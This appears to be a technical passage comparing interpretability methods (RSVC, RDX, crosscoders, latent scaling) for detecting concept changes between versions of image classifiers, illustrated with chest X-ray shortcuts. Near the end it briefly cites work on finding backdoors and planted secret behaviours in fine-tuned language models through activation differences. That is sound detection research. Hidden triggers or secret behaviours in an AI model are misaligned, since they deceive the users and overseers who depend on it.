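Suppose the tester wants to know whether the old version encodes a concept from the new version's dictionary. An obvious approach is to look for a similar column in the old version's U, but two dictionaries may divide the same information differently. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of a dog's ears and snout, which one dictionary could combine in a single concept and another could split into two. They therefore predict the new version's coefficients from all of the old version's activations. The program looks for weights V that minimise:

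(1/n) Σ (A_old V − U_new)² + λ Σ |V|

The second term penalises large weights and pushes many weights to zero, so each prediction depends on relatively few activations. The tester fits V on some images and tests it on others. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients. A score near 1 means the old version encodes the concept, and a score near 0 means a linear formula can't recover it from the old version's activations.

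This invented example has six patches, and each version has two activations and two concepts. After looking at the patches, a radiologist named the old version's concepts "lung edge" and "rib", and the new version's concepts "lung edge" and "drain".

| Patch | Shows | Old activations | New activations | New coefficients (lung edge, drain) | Drain coefficient predicted from old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
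| 1 | Lung edge, drain, rib | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Lung edge | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Lung edge | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Drain | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Drain | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Rib | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0.67 |

In the new version's dictionary, the lung edge is (2, 1) and the drain is (0, 3), so patch 1 has activations (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4). In the old version's dictionary, the lung edge is (1, 2) and the rib is (3, 0).

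To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits the penalty and uses the same patches for fitting and testing. Half of the old version's second activation equals the new version's lung-edge coefficient in every patch, so the similarity for the lung edge is 1. For the drain, the best formula is 0.67 minus a sixth of the second activation. This is only a guess based on the lung edge, and its correlation with the actual coefficients is 0.33. In the other direction, the new version's activations do not help predict the rib, because the best prediction is the same number for every patch, so the update has gained the drain concept and lost the rib concept.

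### Measuring whether an unmatched concept matters

The new version may encode the drain without using it, so RSVC also measures each concept's effect on the output. One measure, concept integrated gradients, increases a patch's coefficients from zero to their actual values in small steps and averages the gradient of the class score along the way. If u is the patch's row of U and h is the rest of the network, then for concept i:

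importance = uᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂h(t·uW)/∂uᵢ dt

The replacement test measures how the mismatch affects the model's output. The program replaces the new version's drain coefficients with those predicted from the old version, rebuilds the activations as UW and recalculates the output. As a baseline, it repeats this with coefficients predicted from the new version's own activations, because those predictions are also imperfect.

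Suppose the new version's head adds the two activations, subtracts 2.5 and applies σ. Patch 4 then has a score of σ(0.5) = 0.62. Replacing its drain coefficient with the predicted value of 0.67 changes its activations from (0, 3) to (0, 2) and lowers its score to σ(−0.5) = 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the decisions change for patches 4 and 5 but not for the other four. If the head ignored the second activation, the replacement would not change any scores.

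### A pink square as an artificial shortcut

To test RSVC on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on NABirds, a bird photograph dataset. For one network, they pasted a small pink square onto about 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, which made the square a shortcut, like a chest drain. For the other, they pasted it onto about half of the pictures of every species, so it did not help tell species apart. Both networks were about 34% accurate on the test set, so overall accuracy would not have distinguished them.

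In the comparison, every eider picture had a square, but only some of the patches did. One concept in the first network's dictionary clearly represented the square, and its similarity score from the second network was about 0. The concepts for the eider's black-and-white plumage and for water still had high scores, so RSVC isolated the shortcut without also marking those two concepts as different. But the test covered only one pair of networks and one planted concept, and the team did not run a rival method on it. A bright pink square is also easier to pick out than a thin grey tube.

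### Ordinary models and repeated training

The team also compared four pairs of existing models. Most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6, but in three of the pairs some fairly important concepts had a poor match. One of these pairs was a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with roughly equal accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of that concept from the transformer's activations were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with people, which suggests the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. In the replacement tests, a worse match led to a larger change in the output, but only for important concepts.

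None of these pairs consists of an old and a new version of one model. The appendix comes closer by comparing networks that the team trained several times under different conditions. Two ResNet-18s with different random starts had very similar concepts. The team also fine-tuned DINO, a pretrained vision transformer, on NABirds from two random seeds. The mean similarity between the two resulting models was 0.89, compared with 0.80 between DINO and a transformer with different pretraining. Even harmless retraining can therefore leave the average well below 1.

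Performance can also fall a lot without many mismatches. The team trained one network without the 169 classes of waterbirds, froze its extractor and retrained its head on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for a network trained on every class, but it had only slightly more dissimilar concepts. Adding car photographs to the training data affected the concepts much more, in both directions.

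The number of mismatches also depends on the settings. Extracting more concepts per class disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones, and a larger penalty λ lowered the scores. An update plan should specify these settings in advance, as with the choice of layers for TCAV.

### What a high similarity score can hide

Two versions can have a high score for a concept and still use it to different degrees. If the maker only trains a new head on a frozen extractor, as Kina and Petersen did, RSVC finds no difference between the two versions' concepts. A tester could still detect a change in use by calculating the drain's importance in each version.

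The choice of images can also raise the score. In the worked example, suppose drains appeared in exactly the patches that showed a lung edge. The old version would then predict the drain coefficient perfectly from the lung edge, so the drain would seem to be a shared concept.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translation, which converts one model's activations into another's through their concept dictionaries, from concept consistency, which means that the concepts match one to one. Training dictionaries for one property did not reliably produce the other. RSVC's regression is closer to translation, so a high score for drains shows that the old version contains the information, perhaps spread over several activations, but not that it has a single matching concept.

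People can check a proposed match by looking at the images, but they sometimes get it wrong. Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the top images for one concept and asked them which of two other sets showed its counterpart. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times higher for concepts with a good alignment score than for those with a poor one.

### RDX: comparing which images are close together

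Dictionaries work least well when two models differ only slightly, as they often will after an update. Testers usually look at the images with the largest coefficients. These tend to be the clearest examples of a concept and may be the same in both versions, so testers can miss differences in less typical images. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) therefore propose RDX in *Representational Difference Explanations*. RDX compares the models first and then looks for groups of images, without building a dictionary for either model.

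The tester runs a set of images through both versions. For each image i, the program ranks all the others by how close their activations are to those of i. If D_new(i, j) = 1, then image j is the nearest neighbour of image i in the new version. Ranks are comparable even if one version produces much larger activations than the other. The program then calculates, for each pair:

G(i, j) = tanh[γ × (D_new(i, j) − D_old(i, j)) / min(D_new(i, j), D_old(i, j))]

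A negative G means the two images are closer together in the new version. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. With γ = 0.1, a pair that moves 100 places from rank 101 to rank 1 has G = tanh(−10) ≈ −1, while a pair that moves 100 places from rank 600 to rank 500 has G = tanh(−0.02) ≈ −0.02.

Next, the program converts G into an affinity, F = exp(−5G), which is about 148 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. It averages the two values for each pair, because j's rank relative to i may differ from i's rank relative to j. Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, then finds groups of images with high affinity to each other. The program discards the group with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains images that both versions arrange the same way, and displays a grid of up to nine images from each of the others. Running the process again with the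 two versions swapped finds groups that exist only in the old one.

If a pneumothorax model had come to rely on drains, X-rays with drains would probably move closer together in its representation, whether or not the patients were ill. A radiologist might then see a grid of nine X-rays that all show a drain, even though nobody had labelled drains or matched any concepts.

The tester can also first align the versions by finding the linear transformation that makes one version's activations as similar as possible to the other's. Differences that remain are more likely to be fundamental, although the team warn that more than one alignment can fit equally well.

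### Known differences in digits and birds

One RDX test compared an earlier and a later snapshot from a single training run of a small network, trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s from MNIST. The earlier snapshot was 94% accurate and the later one 98%. NMF and k-means, a standard clustering method, produced grids that looked the same for both snapshots. A sparse autoencoder, which learns a concept dictionary, gave the false impression that the earlier snapshot separated the digits better. RDX found mixed groups of 3s, 5s and 8s that were close together only in the earlier snapshot, and groups of unusual 3s or 5s that were close together only in the later one.

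In other tests, the team changed the labels. One network learned to classify 5s as 3s and another to classify 9s as 4s. Others trained on a mix of normal and flipped digits, with either the same labels for both or new labels for the flipped ones. RDX's grids showed the expected confusions. In the comparisons the team describes in detail, NMF and k-means had at most two relevant grids out of six.

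One test simulated the loss of a single concept by deleting the score for spotted wings from a concept bottleneck model that scored birds on 112 named features. RDX then compared the complete list of scores with the shortened one. Its groups from the complete list contained mostly birds with spotted wings, while those from the shortened list mixed spotted and plain birds. A variant of NMF produced nearly the same image grids for both lists, with groups such as yellow birds, seabirds and black birds. The deletion left the other 111 scores unchanged, whereas real retraining would usually alter many features at once.

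The team also define a binary success rate, the share of image pairs in a model's grids that are closer together in that model than in the other. Random pairs would give about 0.5. In one comparison involving the relabelled 5s, two variants of RDX scored between 0.80 and 0.88. RDX beat NMF, k-means, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis in every group of tests. But the measure favours RDX, which selects pairs for this property, and the team also used the measure to choose γ. They warn that two methods can have the same rate and still highlight different things. The grids are therefore stronger evidence than the rates.

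### Different groups at the same accuracy

The test most like an update of an ordinary model compared CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. The fine-tuned model's name in its software library suggests its developers also fine-tuned it on ImageNet, so the comparison may cover more than one update.

Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on crows and ravens. A linear classifier scored 79.0% with the original model's activations and 78.7% with the fine-tuned model's. But RDX found different groups in the two models. The original model had one for footprints, while the fine-tuned model had one for large ravens in natural landscapes and another for crows in towns. It's unclear from the grids whether this change is good or bad, because the surroundings could be a useful clue to the species or a misleading shortcut.

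Accuracy on four species of maple rose from 75.2% to 79.6% after fine-tuning. In the five grids specific to the fine-tuned model, 43 of the 45 images belonged to the most common species in their grid, compared with 25 of 45 in the original model's grids. Not all of these differences affected species identification. Classifiers built on either model did reasonably well on two of the fine-tuned model's grids, but on a third, which showed young maples near rocks and water, the fine-tuned model's classifier got eight of the nine images right and the original model's got four.

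The researchers also compared DINO with its successor, DINOv2, on pictures of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 91.8% and 92.1%. However, DINO had one group of low-quality pictures, such as those taken through the glass of an enclosure, and another of animals behind fences. DINOv2's groups mostly followed the type of animal. A chest X-ray model might similarly group images from one machine or one ward.

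### Using these methods on medical images

Neither paper tests its method on medical images, although the RDX paper suggests trying it with radiologists. RSVC runs enlarged image patches through the model. This suited the networks in the paper because their training had included random crops, but an X-ray model trained only on whole images could respond unpredictably. RDX displays whole images, so the nine X-rays in a grid might all show drains and monitoring wires and come from a portable machine. The radiologist would then have to guess which of these features led RDX to group them.

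RDX also misses a change in the head alone, because the ranks stay the same. When the extractor changes, RDX divides the images into the requested number of groups even if the differences are trivial. None of the listed comparisons involves two models that differ only in random seed, so it is unclear what the grids would look like after a harmless update. RDX took 33 seconds on about 5,000 bird photographs, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of images.

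Other researchers are developing similar methods. *SPEC*, from *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025), subtracts one model's table of similarities between images from the other's, then uses the eigenvectors of the result to find groups. Wu, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *KODA*, object that these eigenvectors may reflect structure that both models share. Their own method gives each image a weight, in a list x, and solves:

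maximise xᵀK_A x, subject to xᵀK_B x ≤ ε and ‖x‖ = 1

K_A and K_B are the two models' tables of similarities. The quantity xᵀKx is large when the images with the largest weights are similar to each other, so ε limits how tightly the second model may group the same images. KODA's tests used image-text models and everyday photographs. A maker could state ε in an update plan but would still have to work out what value to allow.

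### Delta-Audit and the limits of heatmaps

A simpler approach is to compare how much each version's score depends on each part of the input. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, replace one input feature at a time with a typical value, such as its average in the training data, and record how far the score for a class falls. The fall is the feature's attribution, φ. They then subtract the old version's attributions from the new version's:

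φⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature j replaced)

Δφⱼ(x) = φⱼ,new(x) − φⱼ,old(x)

They tested this on 45 pairs of classical models, such as random forests and support vector machines, and leave deep image models to future work. One of their three datasets is medical, but it describes each of 569 breast cancer cases with 30 numbers rather than an image. The only images are handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels.

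Hemmat and Fatemi changed the kernel of a support vector machine on the breast cancer data, which alters how the model compares cases. Attributions changed most in the cases whose scores changed most, with a correlation of 0.998. After some changes that they call cosmetic, the ten most important features stayed the same and the changes in attribution matched the changes in score exactly. But in some of these comparisons, the models before and after the change were probably identical. One pair differed only in whether a parameter was set to "scale" or "auto", which give the same value for standardised data like theirs. Another pair used different search algorithms that should find the same nearest neighbours. These results confirm that the calculation works, but not that it can recognise a harmless retraining.

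They suggest accepting an update, after a brief human check, if attributions and scores change together and accuracy improves. They caution that their thresholds are not universal. This rule could be dangerous when a model learns a shortcut. If a model came to rely on drains, its attributions and scores would both change most in patients with drains, so the correlation could be high, and accuracy could improve too.

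A column in a table holds the same measurement for every patient, but a pixel may show lung in one patient's X-ray and a drain in another's. Averaging a pixel's attribution over many patients therefore reveals little. A tester can instead display the attributions for a single X-ray as a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affect the score. As Kondapaneni and colleagues point out in their paper on RSVC, a heatmap shows where the relevant information is, but it can be hard to tell what that information is.

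Suppose the edge of a collapsed lung and a drain lie in the same corner of an X-ray. The old version relies on the edge and the new version on the drain. Covering the corner lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5 in both versions, so Δφ = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, even though the versions use different concepts. The highlighted region can also move when the concept stays the same, for example if the new version relies on a different stretch of the same lung edge. To find out which concept each version relies on, the tester would have to remove only the drain from the image and compare how far each version's score falls.

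## Counting concepts before and after fine-tuning, and false differences

With RSVC and RDX, a person has to look at images to name each difference. A program can instead give each unit of a network (a single activation in a layer) a name from a list of words, and a tester can then count the names before and after an update. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Colors to Classes* with networks they fine-tuned on photographs of birds and microscope images of blood cells.

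### Naming the units of a vision transformer

The team took three vision transformers with different pretraining, including CLIP and DINOv2, and fine-tuned each one on photographs of 200 bird species and, separately, on images of 8 types of blood cell. Accuracy was 80% to 87% on the birds and at least 98% on the blood cells.

To name the units, they used an existing method, CLIP-Dissect, which relies on CLIP's ability to measure how well a word fits an image. The program calculates this fit for 113,305 probe images and 20,000 common English words. It then runs the probe images through the network, finds the ones that activate a unit most strongly, and gives the unit the word with the highest score:

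score = log E[p(word | top images)] − λ log p(word)

The first term is high when the word fits the unit's top images. The second term lowers the score of words that fit many images in general, and λ sets how much.

In an earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect, 20% to 30% of units had no simple description, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the unit names that scored above the average for their layer. This left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer of the pretrained transformers. They then sorted the names into categories with the help of two chatbots and checked the result by hand.

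Early layers of the pretrained transformers had fewer than 100 different concepts, and late layers had about twice as many. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number in late layers, but the size of the drop appears only in a graph. The table shows how each category's share of the named units changed, averaged over the three transformers.

| Category | After training on blood cells | After training on birds |
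|---|---|---|
| Colours | Rose | Rose |
| Textures and materials | Rose | About the same |
| Natural elements and organisms | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Objects and machines | Fell | Fell |
| Activities | Fell | Fell |

The averages do not show how much the models differed. CLIP gained many units for natural elements in its late layers after training on birds, while DINOv2 hardly changed. Yet DINOv2 was the most accurate on birds, probably because it already had suitable features. The amount of concept change is therefore a poor measure of how well a model has learned its new task.

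### A missing name or a lost concept

Dorszewski and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models forgot irrelevant concepts. Their counts support a weaker claim, that fewer words were the best description of at least one unit after fine-tuning. A word can drop out of this count in several ways while the model still represents the concept.

One source of false differences is that the method gives each unit a single word. A unit may respond to two patterns, and many units together may encode a concept that no single unit represents. If a unit responded mainly to violins and slightly to the colour brown, a small change could make brown the stronger response and remove "violin" from the count, even though violins still activate the unit. The team acknowledge that they may not have covered every encoded concept.

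A shift in the cut-off can also remove a name from a unit that hasn't changed. Suppose "feather" scores 0.18 for the same unit in both versions. If the layer's average rises from 0.17 to 0.19, the unit loses that name. Dorszewski and colleagues report that a fixed cut-off gave the same results for fine-tuning, so the shifting cut-off does not explain the overall pattern. It could still mislead a tester who is following one concept.

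The probe images are a bigger problem for medical use because they came from ImageNet and Broden, two collections of everyday scenes, objects and textures. A unit that had learned to detect a cell nucleus with several lobes would be named after whichever everyday pictures activated it, perhaps "purple" or "dotted". Some of the increase in colour and texture concepts could therefore be new cell features under the wrong names. A maker of a chest X-ray model would need X-rays as probe images, a list of radiological terms, and a model such as MedCLIP that can match the two.

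If "chest drain" disappears from the list of concepts after fine-tuning, the manufacturer can train a linear probe for chest drains on each version's activations. Equal accuracy would suggest that the updated model still represents drains, even though the list no longer names them.

### One dictionary for two versions

A concept dictionary avoids the restriction to single units, because each of its entries is a direction that can involve many activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary with more entries than the layer has activations, but it uses only a few of them for any one input. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, give the standard form, where a is the list of activations and â is its reconstruction:

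f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec

minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and fᵢ is the amount of entry i in the input. Column i of W_dec, called the decoder vector, is the entry's direction. The penalty λ Σ fᵢ keeps most fᵢ at zero.

With a separate dictionary for each version, a tester would still have to match the entries, as RSVC does. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary for both versions. It calculates one list of amounts f for each input but gives every entry two decoder vectors, one for each version:

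â_old = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,old + b_old, â_new = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,new + b_new

minimise ‖a_old − â_old‖² + ‖a_new − â_new‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,old‖ + ‖dⱼ,new‖)

The norm ‖d‖ is the length of a vector. If an entry helps to reconstruct only the new version's activations, its old decoder vector should shrink towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the two norms with this formula:

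Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖)]

They call an entry exclusive to the old version if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive to the new version if Δ is at least 0.9. The table applies these limits to four invented entries from a chest X-ray model.

| Entry | Norm in old version | Norm in new version | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Shared |
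| Chest drain | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.96 | Exclusive to new version |
| Rib | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Exclusive to old version |
| Monitoring wires | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | None |

The wires fall between the classes even though their norm has doubled, so a maker that counted only exclusive entries would miss them. The comparison is also sensitive to overall scale. If all of the new version's activations doubled, an unchanged concept would have Δ = 0.75. Minder and colleagues saw a smaller shift of this kind in their data.

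A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that responds to different inputs after retraining, because both versions share the amounts f. For example, the old version might respond only to thick drains and the new one to thin drains as well. The crosscoder could represent the thin drains with an entry exclusive to the new version, and a radiologist might conclude that the old version had not encoded drains at all.

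### How the penalty creates false exclusives

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a drain adds a vector of length 0.4 to the old version's activations and one of length 1.0 to the new version's. Let λ be 0.8 and the amount f be 1. If the old decoder vector points the right way and has length r, it contributes this much to the total that the crosscoder minimises:

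(0.4 − r)² + 0.8r = 0.16 + r²

The lowest value is at r = 0, so the crosscoder removes the old vector completely. For the new version, the same calculation gives a length of 0.6. Δ is therefore 1, and only the new version appears to encode the drain. With the true lengths, Δ would be 0.80, which means that both versions encode the drain but the new one encodes it more strongly.

The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the crosscoder can describe one shared concept with two exclusive entries, one for each version. When f = 1, a shared entry with norms of 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2λ. The two exclusive entries have a penalty of λ each, so their total is also 2λ. They reconstruct the activations equally well, so the objective does not favour the shared entry. A tester could then wrongly report that the update had removed one concept and added another, when both versions had the same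 concept.

To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For an entry that seems exclusive to the new version, they find the multiple β of its new decoder vector that best fits each version's activations, then divide the old version's β by the new version's:

β_old = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f d_new − a_old‖²

ν = β_old / β_new

A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the entry is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that both versions contain it equally. For the drain that the crosscoder had removed, β_old is 0.4/0.6 and β_new is 1.0/0.6, so ν = 0.4, the drain's true relative strength in the old version. The team also calculates the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, which reveals decoupling, and the part it misses, which reveals shrinkage.

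### What the corrections achieved

Minder and colleagues also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the n × k largest amounts, weighted by the decoder norms, and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't directly push decoder vectors to shrink. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive entries take up two of the limited places where a shared entry would take up one.

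Both kinds of crosscoder were tested on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, before and after its developers trained it for chat. Each crosscoder used about 100 entries per input. The crosscoder with the penalty classed 3,176 entries as exclusive to the chat version, but latent scaling showed that most of them were not. Most of the entries that the BatchTopK crosscoder classed as exclusive passed the same test.

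The team then tested whether the entries affected the output by adding the chat version's vectors for selected entries to the original model's activations and running the result through the chat version's remaining layers. If the entries account for the change, this hybrid's predictions should move closer to the chat version's. The team ranked 3,176 BatchTopK entries by Δ and compared the two halves. Near the start of each answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the penalty, entries with a high Δ were not the more important ones.

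Neither dictionary captured the whole change. Even with all the entries, the hybrid closed only 59% of the gap over full answers, and the information the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as useful. Similarly, the maker of an image classifier could obtain a reliable list of exclusive concepts and still miss the one responsible for a new error.

A narrow update is particularly easy to miss. Suppose drains appear in 2% of X-rays and account for 1% of the squared length of the activations in those images. Leaving them out would add only about 0.02% to the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder with limited places would probably use them for common patterns instead. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two versions' activations:

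delta loss = ‖(a_new − a_old) − (W_new − W_old) z‖²

W_new and W_old contain the two sets of decoder vectors. The list z contains the amounts, with zeros for the shared entries. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared entries, so only the other 80% can explain the difference.

They tested the method on ten language models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as believing a false fact or hinting at a secret word. For each model, they selected the three entries with the most one-sided norms, then added or subtracted their vectors while the model was running. They report that this reproducibly changed the trained behaviour in all ten, and that existing crosscoders did not find entries with comparable effects. However, methods that compare the models without a sparse dictionary did equally well, so a maker might not need a crosscoder for this purpose.

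*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) makes a similar objection to ordinary crosscoders. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The paper hypothesises that ordinary crosscoders are too indirect for finding backdoors, because the signal of interest is the change between the models.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary itself

Stage-wise model diffing, another method from 2024, learns each entry's two decoder vectors one after the other instead of together. A tester trains a sparse autoencoder on the old version's activations, then continues training it on the new version's. Each entry keeps its number, so the tester can compare its decoder vector before and after the second stage. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is low, the entry may now represent something else, and the tester should look at its top images again.

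Naghashyar and colleagues used this approach to study how a language model changed when its developers connected it to an image network and trained the two to answer questions about pictures. Starting from an existing dictionary left 3.2% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 5.0% when starting from random numbers. The team then looked for entries that responded to image inputs and were among the 25% with the lowest cosine similarity. About 5% of all entries met both conditions.

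A maker should not copy that threshold, because a quarter of the entries will always be in the lowest 25%, even after a trivial update. The method also requires both versions to have the same architecture and assumes that most directions stay roughly the same, so it suits light fine-tuning but not full retraining.

If the maker uses new images for the second stage, the dictionary may change because of the images rather than the model. To separate the two effects, the maker could first fine-tune the dictionary on the old version's activations for the new images, and then on the new version's.

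### Dictionaries that differ between runs

All these methods depend on a dictionary that may differ each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one dictionary of about 131,000 entries, only 30% also appeared in dictionaries from other runs. Autoencoders trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, so using it to correct for false exclusives may make a dictionary harder to reproduce, although Paulo and Belrose did not test crosscoders.

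Two dictionaries can contain the same information even when their entries don't match. One dictionary might have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). No entry in one closely matches an entry in the other, but each pair can describe every point in the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this kind of pattern in language models in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The unstable entries fell within regions of the activations that reappeared from run to run, and the stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Pooling the distinct entries from several runs produced more stable dictionaries.

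That is reassuring for common concepts but less so for shortcuts. Many of the unstable entries responded to rare, superficial details of the text. A letter in the corner of an X-ray is also rare and superficial, so its entry could be among the least reproducible.

A plausible description is not enough to validate an entry either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

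A maker could measure these errors before comparing two versions. It could train a crosscoder on two copies of the old version, in which case any entry exclusive to one copy would be false. It could also train several crosscoders on the real pair and report only the differences that recur. Neither check would show how much concepts vary when the maker repeats the classifier's training.

### A crosscoder on an image classifier

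Most of this evidence comes from language models, but Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) applied crosscoders to an image classifier in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, in five stages, each with two classes and its own output head. They then trained a crosscoder to learn one dictionary for all five versions of the model, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

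For each stage, they selected the five entries that were most important to the classification. They defined importance as the product of two quantities:

β = average of (label × amount of the entry), γ = w · d

β measures how well the entry predicts the class, and γ measures how strongly the head relies on it. This is the same product of head weights and direction that determines whether a simple head uses a drain, so a crosscoder can help to measure use as well as encoding. The most important entry from the first stage seemed to represent background areas, which is the sort of pattern a maker would want to investigate.

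Accuracy on earlier classes fell as training continued. The important entries did not overlap much more than before, but their decoder vectors generally became shorter, which the team call fading. The team tested whether the old heads were using the wrong directions by building new heads from the updated decoder vectors. This restored accuracy for the first stage but barely helped with the others, so fading was probably the main cause of the drop.

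A fading concept would be easy to miss in a list of exclusive concepts. If an entry's norm fell from 1.0 to 0.6, Δ would be 0.30, which is outside all three classes, so a maker would need to report the change in norm for every important concept. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary and have not tested how much their conclusions depend on variation in the crosscoder.

A maker of medical imaging models might also have too little data to train a crosscoder. Kassem and colleagues trained each of theirs on about 200 million tokens, which are short pieces of text. A vision transformer that splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 patches produces 196 sets of activations per image. Ten thousand X-rays would therefore provide about two million, or 1% as many, and neighbouring patches often show nearly the same thing. A smaller dictionary would need less data but would have fewer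 entries for rare patterns, such as a drain or a printed letter.

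## How shifted images distort a comparison of concepts

All the methods for measuring concepts need probe images, and a new set of images can raise a concept score even if the model is unchanged. Comparing the old version on old images with the new version on new images is therefore as misleading for concept scores as it is for accuracy.

### One model and two sets of probe images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the probe images matter by changing only those images. They explained the same ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets have labels for the objects in each image.

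One method predicts the model's answer from the list of objects in a photograph. With the ADE20k image collection, the most important objects for an ice hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With the Pascal collection, they were a plaything and a road. Another method, NetDissect, names each unit of the network after the object that best matches it. Many of the 123 units received very different names from the two collections (60 units in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units responded strongly to both objects, so units that respond to two objects explain few of the differences.

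The team also fitted CAVs for 32 objects with each collection. The CAVs worked well, with mean AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two CAVs for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For two random directions in this layer, which has 512 activations, the similarity averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 0.04. The two CAVs for an object were therefore little more similar than two random directions.

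Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores, so their result does not show that the scores would differ as much. Many directions in a large layer can separate the same images, and some of them may give similar scores. The team also tested these methods on only one model.

They suspect that the results differ because the two image collections have different contents. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The same label can also cover different kinds of pictures. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. In chest X-rays, "drain" could refer mostly to thick tubes at one hospital and thin ones at another.

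### Later tests of the same effect

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with importance scores, using a scene classifier of the same design, 50 types of scene and 730 concepts. For each scene, they ranked the concepts by importance and divided each rank by the number of concepts to give a score between 0 and 1. Switching between ADE20k and Pascal changed the TCAV scores by 0.41 on average. Two random rankings would differ by about 0.33, but this is a loose comparison because the team left out concepts with no importance. Scores from a reference method that used human labels for every concept also changed by 0.41, so recognising the concepts more accurately would not solve the problem.

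In a simpler experiment, the team trained a small network to separate red and green images from blue and white ones. The training set had equal numbers of each colour, so red and green should matter equally for their class. The team varied the mix of colours in the probe images but kept the network and the list of concepts fixed. Most methods gave red the wrong importance when the probe images contained no red, and the same happened with green. A user could have concluded that red mattered more than green, or the reverse, depending only on the probe images. The team shows the sizes of these errors in a graph but doesn't give the numbers.

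The paper's own method, U-ACE, calculates an uncertainty for each score. With U-ACE, the difference between red and green was not statistically significant even when one of them was missing. U-ACE also reduced the average change between ADE20k and Pascal to 0.19, but it did so partly by giving rare or missing concepts a score near zero. A maker could take such a score as evidence that the model ignores the concept, when in fact the probe images contain too few examples of it.

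*α-TCAV* (2026) treats the model as fixed and attributes the randomness in a TCAV score to the images. A data shift can affect both the fitting of the CAV and the calculation of the score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes averaging the scores from several random image sets. This reduces chance variation but cannot remove a difference that all the sets share, such as one caused by a scanner that only one hospital uses.

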